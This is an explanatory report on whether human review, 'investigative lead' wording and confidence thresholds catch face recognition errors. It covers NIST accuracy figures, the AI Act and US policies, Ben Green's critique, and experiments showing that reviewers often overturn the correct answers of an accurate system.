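# Human Verification of Face Recognition Matches: Interface Safeguards and the Evidence on Them

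## How does face recognition produce a match, and what is left for a person to decide?

Face recognition software compares faces in photographs or video to identify a person or check their identity. Border posts use it to compare travellers with their passports. Police use it to search photo databases for an unknown suspect, and police and shops use it to pick out particular people as they walk past a camera. The software sometimes matches a picture to the wrong person, and police may then arrest someone who had nothing to do with the crime. Makers and users of the software usually respond that it only makes suggestions and that a person makes the decision. How well that person can catch mistakes depends on what the software shows them and how well people compare faces.

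### From a photograph to a score

Suppose a shop's security camera has recorded a man using a stolen bank card, and nobody in the shop knows him. An officer picks one frame from the recording to use as the probe image, the picture of the unknown person that goes into the comparison. The officer may crop it, correct its colours or alter it more heavily before running the search. These choices affect the result before the software starts. The *Facial Recognition Primer*, a guide for defence lawyers from the U.S. National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), warns that such editing changes the reliability of a search in unpredictable ways.

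The software first locates a face in the frame, then converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers. In current systems, a neural network does this conversion. It is trained on many photographs to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors for pictures of different people. The individual numbers do not generally correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose, so anyone who wants to check the system's work has to look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

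Next comes the comparison with the vector of another face. The usual measure, as Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, explain, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For vectors *a* and *b*:

$$s(a,b)=\cos\theta=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides that sum by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. This similarity score is the system's measure of how alike two faces are. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

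In the last step, the system compares the similarity score with a threshold chosen by whoever sets it up, and reports no match if the score is lower. The research system that Mueller and colleagues used returned scores between −0.1 and 1 for their photographs, with the threshold at 0.3. They thought people would find a threshold of 0.5 easier to understand, so they rescaled the scores before showing them to participants. A raw score of 0.65 became 0.75, and a raw score of 0.1 became 0.25. Rescaling changed only the numbers, which is a good reason not to read "0.75" on a screen as a 75 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same man.

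### What appears on the screen

In one-to-one matching, the system decides whether two face images show the same person. At an automated airport gate, the traveller scans a passport, a camera takes a picture, and the system compares it with the passport photo. If a person is involved, they see the two faces and a verdict of match or mismatch, perhaps with the score.

The police have no name to start from, so they must run a one-to-many search on the frame from the shop. The system compares this frame, called the probe image, with every face in a database, which may hold booking photos, driving licence pictures, passport photos or images a company has collected from the internet. It ranks the faces by similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list.

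The reviewer's task depends on whether the search uses a threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), a report from the U.S. standards institute that tests these algorithms, labels a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". An investigation search always returns the same number of faces, however poor the likeness, while an identification search can return none. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's account of the same test, explains that in an investigation search the reviewer has to find the right person if he is on the list and reject every candidate if he is not. If the man from the shop has no photograph in the database, all the "matches" are misidentifications, as NACDL points out. The screen looks much the same whether or not he is on the list.

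Live facial recognition runs this second kind of search on every face that passes a camera. It compares each face with a watchlist, a small database of people the operator wants to find, and alerts staff at once when a score reaches the threshold. Staff typically see the camera's picture next to the watchlist picture while the person is walking away.

### Two kinds of error, and how often they happen

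A false match links the probe image to the wrong person. A missed match occurs when the right person is in the database but the system does not report him. Raising the threshold generally reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both errors in algorithms that developers submit to its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. For one-to-many searches, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the database that still return somebody. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person. NIST (2021) writes these rates as FPIR(N, T) and FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people in the database, R the number of candidates examined and T the threshold. An advertised accuracy figure therefore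 means little without the database size and threshold, and a figure for missed matches also depends on how many candidates somebody examines.

NIST released its most recent one-to-many results on 4 September 2026. According to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, a trade press report in Biometric Update, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false positive rate is 0.3 per cent, or three in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. At that setting, an algorithm from TrueSight Laboratories missed 0.05 per cent of the people it should have found among 1.6 million. SenseTime's algorithm missed about 0.1 per cent when both pictures were mugshots and 0.7 per cent when one came from a webcam.

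Poorer pictures raise the miss rate much further. In August 2026, Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reported one Idemia algorithm's results on several kinds of image, with the false positive rate again at 0.3 per cent. The algorithm missed 0.05 per cent of people in mugshot searches (one in 2,000) and 0.55 per cent in webcam searches. It missed 4.74 per cent when the pictures came from visa files and self-service kiosks, and 7.50 per cent (about one in 13) when the probe showed a face from the side. Twenty-five other algorithms did better on profiles, so side views need not raise the miss rate this much. The article also gives two miss rates for a gallery of 12 million, 0.05 and 1.11 per cent. The higher rate was measured at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but the article does not say whether that explains the whole difference.

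None of these image types is a frame from a shop's security camera. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, gives results for a closer case, a public collection of faces from surveillance footage. When researchers matched that footage against still photographs, the best systems ranked the right person first about 73 per cent of the time. This standard is easier than NIST's in one respect, since the right face only has to come first and need not clear a threshold. NIST may provide more evidence on difficult images after it reopens its one-to-many evaluation, which it plans to do on 30 November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, the new datasets cover more cameras, more variation in image quality and longer gaps between photographs.

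Accuracy also varies between demographic groups. In a 2019 study of nearly 200 algorithms, NIST found such differences in most of them.

All these numbers describe software working alone. NIST's one-to-many reports cover the performance of algorithms, not of the people in police departments who review the candidates. According to NACDL's primer, no study had established error rates for a representative sample of real investigative searches, which involve hand-picked frames, edited images and human reviewers, by the time the primer was published.

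### Why the score is not the chance of being right

The rescaled scores in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues show that the number on the screen depends on the choice of scale. More fundamentally, that number alone cannot give the probability that a reported match is correct, because the probability depends on facts that the two pictures do not contain, above all how likely the person was to be in the database.

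Let π be the share of searches in which the person really is in the database. Leaving aside searches that link such a person to somebody else, the share of reported matches that are correct is:

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FNIR})}{\pi\,(1-\mathrm{FNIR})+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPIR}}$$

Suppose an algorithm has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent. If half of all searches are for people in the database, 99.7 per cent of its matches are correct. If only one search in 100 is for someone in the database, the figure drops to 76 per cent, even though the algorithm and its threshold are the same. Live facial recognition is usually closer to the second case, since most people who walk past a camera are not on a watchlist.

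The size of the database also matters. If a threshold lets two different people match once in a million comparisons, false matches will be very rare at a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller. At the same threshold, a search of 1.6 million photographs would produce 1.6 false matches on average for a person who is not in the database. Developers can and do set stricter thresholds for searches, but a user who assumes that a "high" score means the same thing in both kinds of system will be badly misled.

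### Who decides, and why the comparison is hard

Several people may handle a match after the software produces it. A reviewer compares the faces and accepts or rejects the system's suggestion. An investigator receives the result and chooses what other evidence to collect. An officer or guard then acts on it by stopping, questioning or arresting someone. At a passport desk, one person does all of this. In a police inquiry, three people may do these jobs with different information. The reviewer sees the whole candidate list, while the investigator may get one name and one photograph, and the arresting officer perhaps only a warrant. The others learn of any doubts the reviewer had only if someone passes them on.

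The reviewer's job, comparing pictures of strangers, is harder than it sounds. Most people are good at recognising faces they know, even from a bad photograph, but people are much worse at matching unfamiliar ones. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, put the average person's error rate at 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the test. They also reanalysed data from 101 people who had judged 84 pairs of faces without help, with half of the pairs showing the same person. The average score was 75.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

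Individual accuracy varies widely around the average. Carragher and colleagues note that some people are consistently perfect or nearly so, while others barely beat chance, and that training does little to improve their accuracy. Accuracy also falls as the task goes on and under time pressure. According to Mueller and colleagues, changes in viewpoint, image quality and age make the comparison harder, so many of the images that are difficult for the software are also difficult for the reviewer.

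People who check faces for a living are not reliably better at it than novices. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers scored no better than untrained participants. One study did find that German passport officers beat novices, but officers with more years of service did worse, which hints that their initial training may have helped and their experience had not. Two groups are reliably better: professional facial examiners, who compare faces as forensic specialists, and "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for faces. A rule that "a human" must check the match can be met by someone from any of these groups. NACDL reports that no national standard in the United States requires reviewers to have any training.

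Mismatches are also rarer in real work than in laboratory tests. Most travellers, for example, carry their own passports. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that Mueller and colleagues describe, people missed about 25 per cent of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50 per cent when only one pair in ten was. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals. An accurate system may therefore make its rare errors harder to spot, because the person checking its matches gets used to accepting them.

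The wrong candidates in a search usually look like the person in the probe image, because the software picked them for that resemblance from perhaps millions of faces. A larger database gives it more lookalikes to find. Mueller and colleagues report earlier evidence that people and algorithms tend to misjudge the same pairs of faces. Some of the software's mistakes are obvious to a human, and a reviewer can be useful there, but human review is worth less when the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the software.

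Finally, the reviewer has usually seen the system's answer before comparing the pictures. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other evidence should overrule it. It is related to what Carragher and colleagues call overreliance, in which people who trust a system too much leave the decision to it and stop noticing its errors. Inability to tell the faces apart can produce the same mistake, since a reviewer who accepts a false match might have accepted that pair without the suggestion. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to compare judgements of similar pairs made with and without the suggestion. People can also trust a good system too little and reject its correct answers.

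Makers and users of face recognition rely on three safeguards to ensure that a person makes the decision. The first is required human verification, which is mandatory under some rules. A person must compare the faces and confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The second is assistive wording, which describes the system as an assistant or its result as an investigative lead. A lead may direct further inquiry but does not establish identity or justify an arrest. The third is hiding low-confidence matches, so that the user doesn't see results with a similarity score below the threshold.

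## What are the three safeguards, and who asks for them?

The three safeguards act at different points in a search. In the case of the stolen bank card, a threshold would remove the weakest matches before anyone saw them. A reviewer would then compare the remaining faces with the frame from the shop, and a notice on the result would warn the investigator that the name was only a lead. A stranger who closely resembles the thief could still get past all three by scoring above the threshold, convincing the reviewer and reaching the investigator as a lead worth pursuing.

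### Required human verification

Required human verification is meant to catch the software's false matches after the search and before anyone questions or arrests the matched person. It works only if the reviewer can see the error, which is often hard with pictures of strangers.

The FBI has such a rule for its mugshot database, which police across the United States can search. *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco* (2019), an FBI official's testimony to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, describes the procedure. An officer submits a probe image, and the system returns photographs of between 2 and 50 people, with 20 as the default. The officer's own agency then compares the faces manually. With the default of 20, the reviewer has to reject at least 19, since at most one can be the person in the probe image. Since December 2017, FBI policy has required users to complete training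 in face comparison before they search. A separate FBI unit, FACE Services, compares faces for the bureau's own agents and sends them a "most likely candidate" to investigate further.

Companies that sell face recognition leave most of this to their customers. Amazon's cloud service Rekognition returns a similarity score between 0 and 100. Under its October 2024 service card from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, customers decide what counts as a match by setting a threshold, using human judgement or combining the two. The card recommends human review "where appropriate" if a decision affects someone's rights or access to essential services. Elsewhere, AWS gives an example that needs no reviewer: an employee shows a badge and their face also matches at 99 per cent. For public safety uses, AWS recommends that people verify the results and that nobody make a decision on the system's output alone.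 This recommendation now applies to fewer cases because AWS has a moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face matching in criminal investigations.

Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* makes "meaningful human oversight" a condition of building its Face service into a product. *Guidance for integration and responsible use of Face* says that the people who judge the results may have no experience with AI systems, and it advises customers to train them and keep evaluating their work. Microsoft also bars U.S. police departments from using the service.

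In some of these rules, the human is there to catch missed matches rather than false ones. Microsoft tells customers to avoid using Face where neither a person nor a second method of verification is available, citing the harm from missed matches, such as refusing an essential service to someone entitled to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) describes a similar case in U.S. border control, where the agency's system compares a traveller's live photograph with a gallery and returns "match" or "no match". An official then manually checks any traveller who gets a "no match". This helps a genuine traveller whom the system has failed to recognise, but a false match would not trigger the check.

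Verification can also mean investigating further rather than comparing faces. Clearview AI sells police a search of billions of images. Its contract with a Louisiana law enforcement agency, quoted by Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says officers "must conduct further research in order to verify identities". Checking where a suspect was on the day of the crime would count as further research, but looking again at the two photographs hardly would. Face comparisons also vary in rigor. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes a quick "assessment" at a checkpoint from the more rigorous "review" used in investigations and the still more rigorous "examination" used in forensic work. Reviews and examinations should include verification by an additional person. A rule that requires only "human review" doesn't specify which of these the agency must do.

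### Assistive wording

Assistive wording is meant to prevent a later mistake, in which an investigator treats a possible match as proof and arrests someone based on it. It takes effect when the reviewer passes the result to whoever will act on it, and it depends on that person reading the warning and then looking for other evidence.

The best-known version comes from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), a professional body for police leaders. In a passage quoted by Wessler, the IACP calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", which officers must then corroborate with other facts. Police Chief Magazine likewise says that the images are for generating leads and must never be the only basis for police action. In a notice about the FBI's system, the Department of Justice (2016) said that a full set of ten fingerprints can establish a positive identification,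 while a face photograph can only be returned as an investigative lead.

The wording sometimes describes the software itself. According to Biometric Update's *US senators seek balance between facial recognition benefits, risks for investigations*, Senator Tom Cotton cited a statement by two police associations when he called face recognition an "investigative assistant" that does not replace the human element. An officer can't tell from the word "assistant" what to do next. The FBI's rule is more useful because it forbids users to present a photograph as a positive identification or to act on it alone.

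The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) shows how a police force combines the wording with human checks. The centre belongs to the Indiana State Police and runs searches for other agencies. A trained analyst runs the probe image, normally unaltered, and compares the returned candidates with it by hand. If one looks likely, the analyst "should" send the original image and the findings to a colleague for peer review. If the colleague agrees, the analyst looks into the candidate's background and compares it with the known facts of the case before passing on the lead. The results are advisory and do not establish probable cause, the level of evidence U.S. police need for an arrest.

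The policy also warns, in capitals, that a result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT". Detroit's 2019 policy, which Wessler quotes, contains the same words, also in capitals, followed by a nearly identical sentence on the need for further investigation. Detroit police made at least two wrongful arrests under that policy. Indiana's procedure is much more specific than its warning, so anyone assessing the policy should look at whether analysts carry out the background check and peer review.

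Many policies forbid action based "solely" on a match, but weak additional evidence could be enough to comply. The Orlando police policy quoted by Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group, requires officers to rely on the agency's "own identity determination" as well as the search. An officer could satisfy that rule if a witness picked the matched man from a set of photographs. But the software chose him because he resembles the suspect, and the witness may have picked him for the same reason.

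### Hiding low-confidence matches

A confidence threshold is meant to keep reviewers from accepting poor resemblances by hiding low-scoring matches from them. It removes only the wrong matches that get low scores, so a lookalike with a high score still reaches the reviewer.

Microsoft builds the safeguard into its definition of a candidate list, which contains only the faces that score above the threshold. Its documentation also warns customers not to read the score as a probability. Amazon has blurred this point in public statements by calling the threshold a level of "confidence", and it has given different figures for it. In 2018, the ACLU reported that Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress to arrest photographs. In a reply reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*,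 Amazon objected that its default of 80 per cent suited general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99 per cent. Yet Amazon's statement in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software* gives "at least 95%" for law enforcement. Amazon later proposed industry-wide rules that included both a 99 per cent threshold and human review for police use, according to ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition*.

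Even a high threshold lets some errors through. The AWS service card reports a test of Rekognition by iBeta, an outside laboratory, with the threshold at 95. In the demographic group with the most false matches, Rekognition correctly rejected 99.99988 per cent of pairs that showed different people. At that rate, a search of a million photographs would still return about one stranger with a score above 95. The test used clear, well-lit pictures, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen with a frame from a shop's camera.

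Raising the threshold further can exclude the right person, who may also have a low score. The FBI's figures may explain why investigators want to see more than the best match. The algorithm that the bureau selected in 2018 ranked the right person first in 99.12 per cent of test searches and among the first 50 in 99.72 per cent, according to Del Greco. Lengthening the list from one candidate to 50 therefore found the right person in another six searches per 1,000, but it also gave the reviewer at least 49 wrong faces every time. The Michigan State Police set its system to return 243 candidates per search, however low their scores, according to the ACLU (2024), which cites an analyst's sworn testimony.

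### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human checks. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those for remote biometric identification, which identify people at a distance without their active involvement. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

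Paragraph 5 of Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as an automated passport gate. It also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Private companies would have no such exception, so a shop could face a stricter requirement than a police force.

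Article 26(10) generally requires police to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, when they search recorded images. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime, which would probably cover searching for the man in the shop. The same paragraph forbids police to rely on the system's output alone for a decision that harms a person legally, but it does not specify how much other evidence they need.

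None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, that law entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 5 of the Act, which restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, already applies. It too forbids police to take harmful legal decisions based solely on the system's output.

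In the United States, the rules depend largely on the state. A Washington law in force since 2021 requires "meaningful human review" when a state or local agency uses face recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. The law also forbids police to use a result as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, applies a similar ban to probable cause and positive identification, and requires additional evidence that the police obtained independently. A reviewer's opinion that the two faces match would probably not count as such evidence, because it is based on the same pictures.

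Other legislatures have tried to control what happens before or after the comparison. Montana bars police from using a sketch as the probe image, according to the ACLU. In Florida, two bills in the 2026 session would have barred police from putting someone identified by face recognition in a lineup without an independent reason to suspect them. Neither bill received a hearing, according to Right on Crime. By the ACLU's count, more than 20 jurisdictions had instead halted most or all police or government use of face recognition by January 2024.

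These laws regulate people's duties much more than the screens they use. Article 14 requires a design that supports oversight, but neither it nor the Washington and Maryland laws specify whether the reviewer sees a similarity score or how many candidates appear. More concrete instructions come from agencies and researchers. The FBI sets the range for how many candidates its list can contain, and its specialists narrow the results further before an agent sees them. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, reported in 2016 that agents received at most the top one or two photographs. If the analyst finds no likely match, the Indiana centre sends the requesting officer no candidate photographs, which keeps that officer from picking one out of a rejected list.

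The Perpetual Line-Up's *Model Face Recognition Use Policy*, written by researchers at Georgetown University's law school, would require examiners to compare candidates with the original probe image, never with an enhanced copy, and to submit their conclusions for peer review. Examiners would send the requesting officer at most two images, but would still have to work through the long list of lookalikes themselves.

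### The case for the safeguards, and Ben Green's objection

Supporters of these safeguards first point to the software's usefulness in investigations. The Major Cities Chiefs Association (2021), which represents police leaders in large cities, credits it with producing usable leads and closing cases faster. Biometric Update reported that Miami's assistant police chief, Armando Aguilar, told senators about a Florida International University study that found detectives solved a much higher share of cases when they used AI tools. Supporters argue that if a result is only a lead, a false match should take up some of an investigator's time but not cause anyone to lose their freedom. AWS's *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence* similarly argues for using the software only to narrow the field before human analysis.

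The FBI offers its own record as evidence. Del Greco told Congress that police had sent the mugshot system 152,565 search requests between fiscal year 2017 and April 2019, and that FACE Services had run 390,186 searches. She said the FBI had found no civil liberties violations or misuse in either case, and that no user had complained about accuracy. This helps show whether staff followed the rules, but she gave no rate of wrong identifications. The audit of FACE Services that she described checked a sample of searches against privacy law and FBI policy. A careful analyst can follow every rule and still choose the wrong face, and an agent who receives that face may never find out.

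Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, rejects the reasoning behind such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies on many kinds of software. These policies rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, but Green argues from research on human–algorithm decisions that people are mostly unable to do this. In his view, requiring human oversight therefore gives little protection while making a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts the blame for errors from the vendor and the agency's leaders to the employee using the tool. Face recognition fits this last point well because vendors leave the final decision to their customers, and police policies leave it to the investigator.

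Green would keep people in the process, but he wants the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. For a police force, this would mean testing whether its own reviewers catch false matches before relying on them to do so.

One reply is that other measures accompany the human check. Sujit Raman, then an associate deputy attorney general at the U.S. Justice Department, said that "a trained human being is always in the loop" at the FBI, and he argued that trust in the technology also comes from training manuals, work logs, privacy assessments and audits. These answer part of Green's complaint, because they make the agency accountable as well as the reviewer. They can improve the reviewer's accuracy only if someone uses them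 to find wrong identifications and work out why they happened.

Supporters can also reply that an imperfect check is better than none. Suppose a police force's searches produce ten false matches a year and its reviewers catch five. If the force would run those searches anyway, the reviewers spare five people from a mistaken investigation. Green's objection is strongest when the force would not have adopted the software without the promise of human review. In that case, the other five people would come under suspicion only because the force adopted the software, and it would have to weigh that harm against the crimes it solved with the software.

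## Does a person who checks the system's answer catch its mistakes?

Psychologists have mostly studied the simplest form of the human check, in which a participant sees two faces and the system's answer, "same" or "different", and then makes the final decision. This one-to-one task is more like a passport check than the search for the man with the stolen bank card, but a police reviewer working through a candidate list also has to compare one face with another. An early study by Fysh and Bindemann and another, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed that people's judgements shift towards the system's answer even when it is wrong. Neither measured how the same people performed without the system, so they couldn't show whether its help made people better or worse overall.

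### Five experiments with a simulated system

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, filled this gap with five experiments on 608 people in the UK, recruited online and paid £2.50 each. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with the system's answer on the screen. Half the pairs in each set showed the same person. The answer appeared under the question as "Computer says:", followed by "same" or "different". A control group always saw "offline" instead, so any change in that group's scores had to come from something other than the system, such as practice or tiredness. Participants could look at the faces for as long as they liked, and the instructions told them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

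The real neural network behind the simulation judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing its answer on a few pairs. In most of the experiments, they chose the pairs whose similarity scores were closest to the threshold, since a real system would be most likely to fail there.

In the first experiment, the system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs (97.6 per cent), and participants knew this figure. The 53 people who saw its answers scored 75.5 per cent alone and 83.5 per cent with its help, while the 46 people in the control group stayed at about 75 per cent. The system therefore improved people's accuracy by eight percentage points, but they would have scored 97.6 per cent if they had copied its every answer.

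The other experiments changed one thing at a time. The table shows the groups that received help, with their average accuracy before and after.

| Experiment | System alone | People | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: "same" or "different" only | 97.6% | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 1b: similarity score added | 97.6% | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 2a: good system, accuracy known | 92.9% | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% |
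| 2a: poor system, accuracy known | 54.8% | 46 | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 2b: good system, accuracy unknown | 92.9% | 52 | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 2b: poor system, accuracy unknown | 54.8% | 49 | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 3: system wrong on easy pairs | 90.5% | 38 | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 3: system wrong on hard pairs | 90.5% | 47 | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every group with an accurate system improved but still did worse than its system. An agency whose staff now compare faces unaided would probably gain from a good system. But if an agency already has a good system, adding a person to catch its errors might lead to more errors.

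People who used the poor system, which was barely better than chance, did about as well as they had alone. This was true even in experiment 2b, where participants had heard only that the system would be right on "most" trials. These results count against the simplest account of automation bias, in which people do whatever the computer suggests. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can roughly gauge a system's quality as they work with it, perhaps by noticing mistakes on pairs they find easy.

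Judging whether the system is right about one particular pair is harder. In the first experiment, participants answered about 70 of 84 pairs correctly on average, and so got about 14 wrong. The system was wrong on only two pairs, so at least about 12 of the participants' errors were on pairs that it had judged correctly. Participants knew that the system was right 97.6 per cent of the time, but they still overruled it, usually wrongly.

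They also repeated some of the system's mistakes. When it wrongly labelled two different people "same", their accuracy on those pairs fell 15 points from the level without help, compared with three points in the control group. When it wrongly labelled two pictures of one person "different", their accuracy fell five points, while the control group's rose five. The experiment included only four wrongly labelled pairs, two of each kind, so the sizes of these effects may depend heavily on the particular faces used.

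### Errors that should have been obvious

Human review could be defended as a way to catch only glaring errors, not subtle ones. Carragher and Hancock tested whether people catch glaring errors in their third experiment. For one group, they put the system's wrong answers on pairs that 89 to 99 per cent of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. They predicted that people would overrule these mistakes, accept the system's other answers and so be more accurate than the system.

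Contrary to the prediction, the group scored 82.9 per cent, below the system's 90.5 and almost exactly the same as another group whose system made its errors on the hardest pairs. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system mislabelled them, but by less than on the hard pairs.

Most people may still have caught the obvious errors, because nearly everyone starts out able to judge those pairs, and accuracy can drop somewhat and still leave many correct answers. The scores suggest that many of the participants' mistakes came from overruling the system when it was right. The system was right on 76 pairs and wrong on eight, and participants averaged just under 70 correct. They would have got about six of those 76 pairs wrong if they corrected none of the system's errors, and about 14 wrong if they corrected all eight.

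### When does a checker improve on the system?

A short calculation shows why beating an accurate system is so difficult. Let *a* be the probability that the system is right. When it is right, the person keeps its answer with probability *k*. When it is wrong, the person corrects it with probability *r*. The final answer can be right in either of these ways, so the accuracy of the two together is:

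$$T = ak + (1-a)r$$

The person improves on the system only if *T* is greater than *a*. Subtracting *ak* from both sides gives:

$$(1-a)\,r > a\,(1-k)$$

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person repairs an error, and the right side is the share in which the person spoils a right answer. Dividing by *a* gives the highest proportion of right answers that the person can afford to overturn:

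$$1-k < \frac{(1-a)\,r}{a}$$

If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and a person corrects 40 per cent of its errors, then in 1,000 cases the system makes 50 errors and the person corrects 20. The check adds more errors than it removes if the person also changes more than 20 of the 950 right answers, about 2.1 per cent, to wrong ones.

The more accurate the system, the fewer correct answers a person can spoil before checking does more harm than good. Suppose, again for illustration, that the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the person corrects half its errors. In 100,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors and the person corrects 50. Checking then makes the results worse overall if the person spoils more than 50 of the 99,900 correct answers, or about one in 2,000. People who often get these comparisons wrong by themselves can stay under that limit only by accepting almost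 everything the system gives them, which means they will also accept most of its errors.

Participants in an experiment by Carragher and colleagues missed a much easier break-even target. In the experiment, 160 people in the United States judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system that was right on 38. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 per cent with the system's help, still below the system's own 95. They corrected about 1.1 of its two errors on average, so *r* was about 0.56. To break even, they could have overturned no more than 1.1 of its 38 right answers, or 2.9 per cent. Their overall score implies that they overturned about 2.6, or 6.8 per cent, which is more than twice the number of errors they corrected.

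A person who becomes more willing to accept the system's answers will usually keep more of the right ones and correct fewer of the wrong ones, although the calculation treats *k* and *r* as if they could vary independently. To raise both at once, the person needs to get better at comparing faces or have some way of telling which of the system's answers to doubt.

### Trust and individual ability

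Carragher and colleagues ran their experiment to test whether trust in the system explains who uses it well. Before the second half of the experiment, they asked participants whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 who said yes improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who said no.

However, the more trusting participants were worse at catching errors. Without the system's answer, both groups judged about 1.55 out of two similarly difficult pairs correctly. When the system showed a wrong answer, the trusting group's average dropped to 1.06 and the distrustful group's to 1.33. This comparison was exploratory, the distrustful group was small and each person saw only two errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The direction makes sense, since people who trust an accurate system accept its few wrong answers along with its many right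 ones. An agency that chose reviewers by overall accuracy could therefore select people who are less likely to stop a false match.

Some participants also did much better than the averages. Of the 160 participants, 37 scored higher than the system, including 15 who made no mistakes. Another 37 matched its score of 95 per cent. Eight of them copied every answer, while eight others corrected both of the system's errors but overturned two of its right answers. An overall score therefore can't distinguish a person who copies the system from one who corrects all its errors but makes as many new ones.

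People who matched or beat the system had scored 85.7 per cent without its help, compared with 79.2 per cent for the rest, which suggests that skilled reviewers are worth finding. But the system made only two errors, so one or two lucky answers could put someone above it. The test was also easier than the researchers intended. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people's accuracy without the system did not predict how much they gained from it, so skill may raise the final score without making someone better at using the help.

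Participants' confidence in their face matching before the task had no significant relationship to how well they did, so asking for volunteers who feel confident would be a poor way to find good checkers. Participants were more realistic about how they would do with the system. They knew it was right 95 per cent of the time but predicted an average score of 81.5 per cent with its help, and only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the system alone.

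*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, published in January 2026, similarly concludes that algorithms outperform most people, even when those people have the algorithm's help.

### Harder pairs

Reviewers most need help when the faces are hard to compare, which is also when they are least able to tell whether the help is any good. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) studied this in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, with 320 people from five European countries. Each participant judged 30 pairs of faces, 24 of which showed the same person. Participants answered first, then saw the system's suggestion with a similarity score and could change their answer. People working without a system scored 67 per cent on the moderately difficult set of pairs and 57 per cent on the harder set.

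A system that was right 95 per cent of the time raised accuracy from 71 to 80 per cent on the moderate pairs and from 58 to 65 per cent on the hard ones. A system that was right only 5 per cent of the time lowered accuracy from 64 to 61 per cent on the moderate pairs and from 54 to 38 per cent on the hard ones. Asked afterwards how useful the system had been, people who had worked on the moderate pairs rated the accurate system above the inaccurate ones, while people who had worked on the hard pairs rated them about the same.

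No agency would knowingly use a system that is wrong 19 times in 20, so the collapse is weak evidence of how much harm a real system would do. The ratings are more informative. If people can gauge a system's quality by spotting its mistakes on easy faces, as Carragher and Hancock suggest, a reviewer who sees only blurred security footage may never be able to do so.

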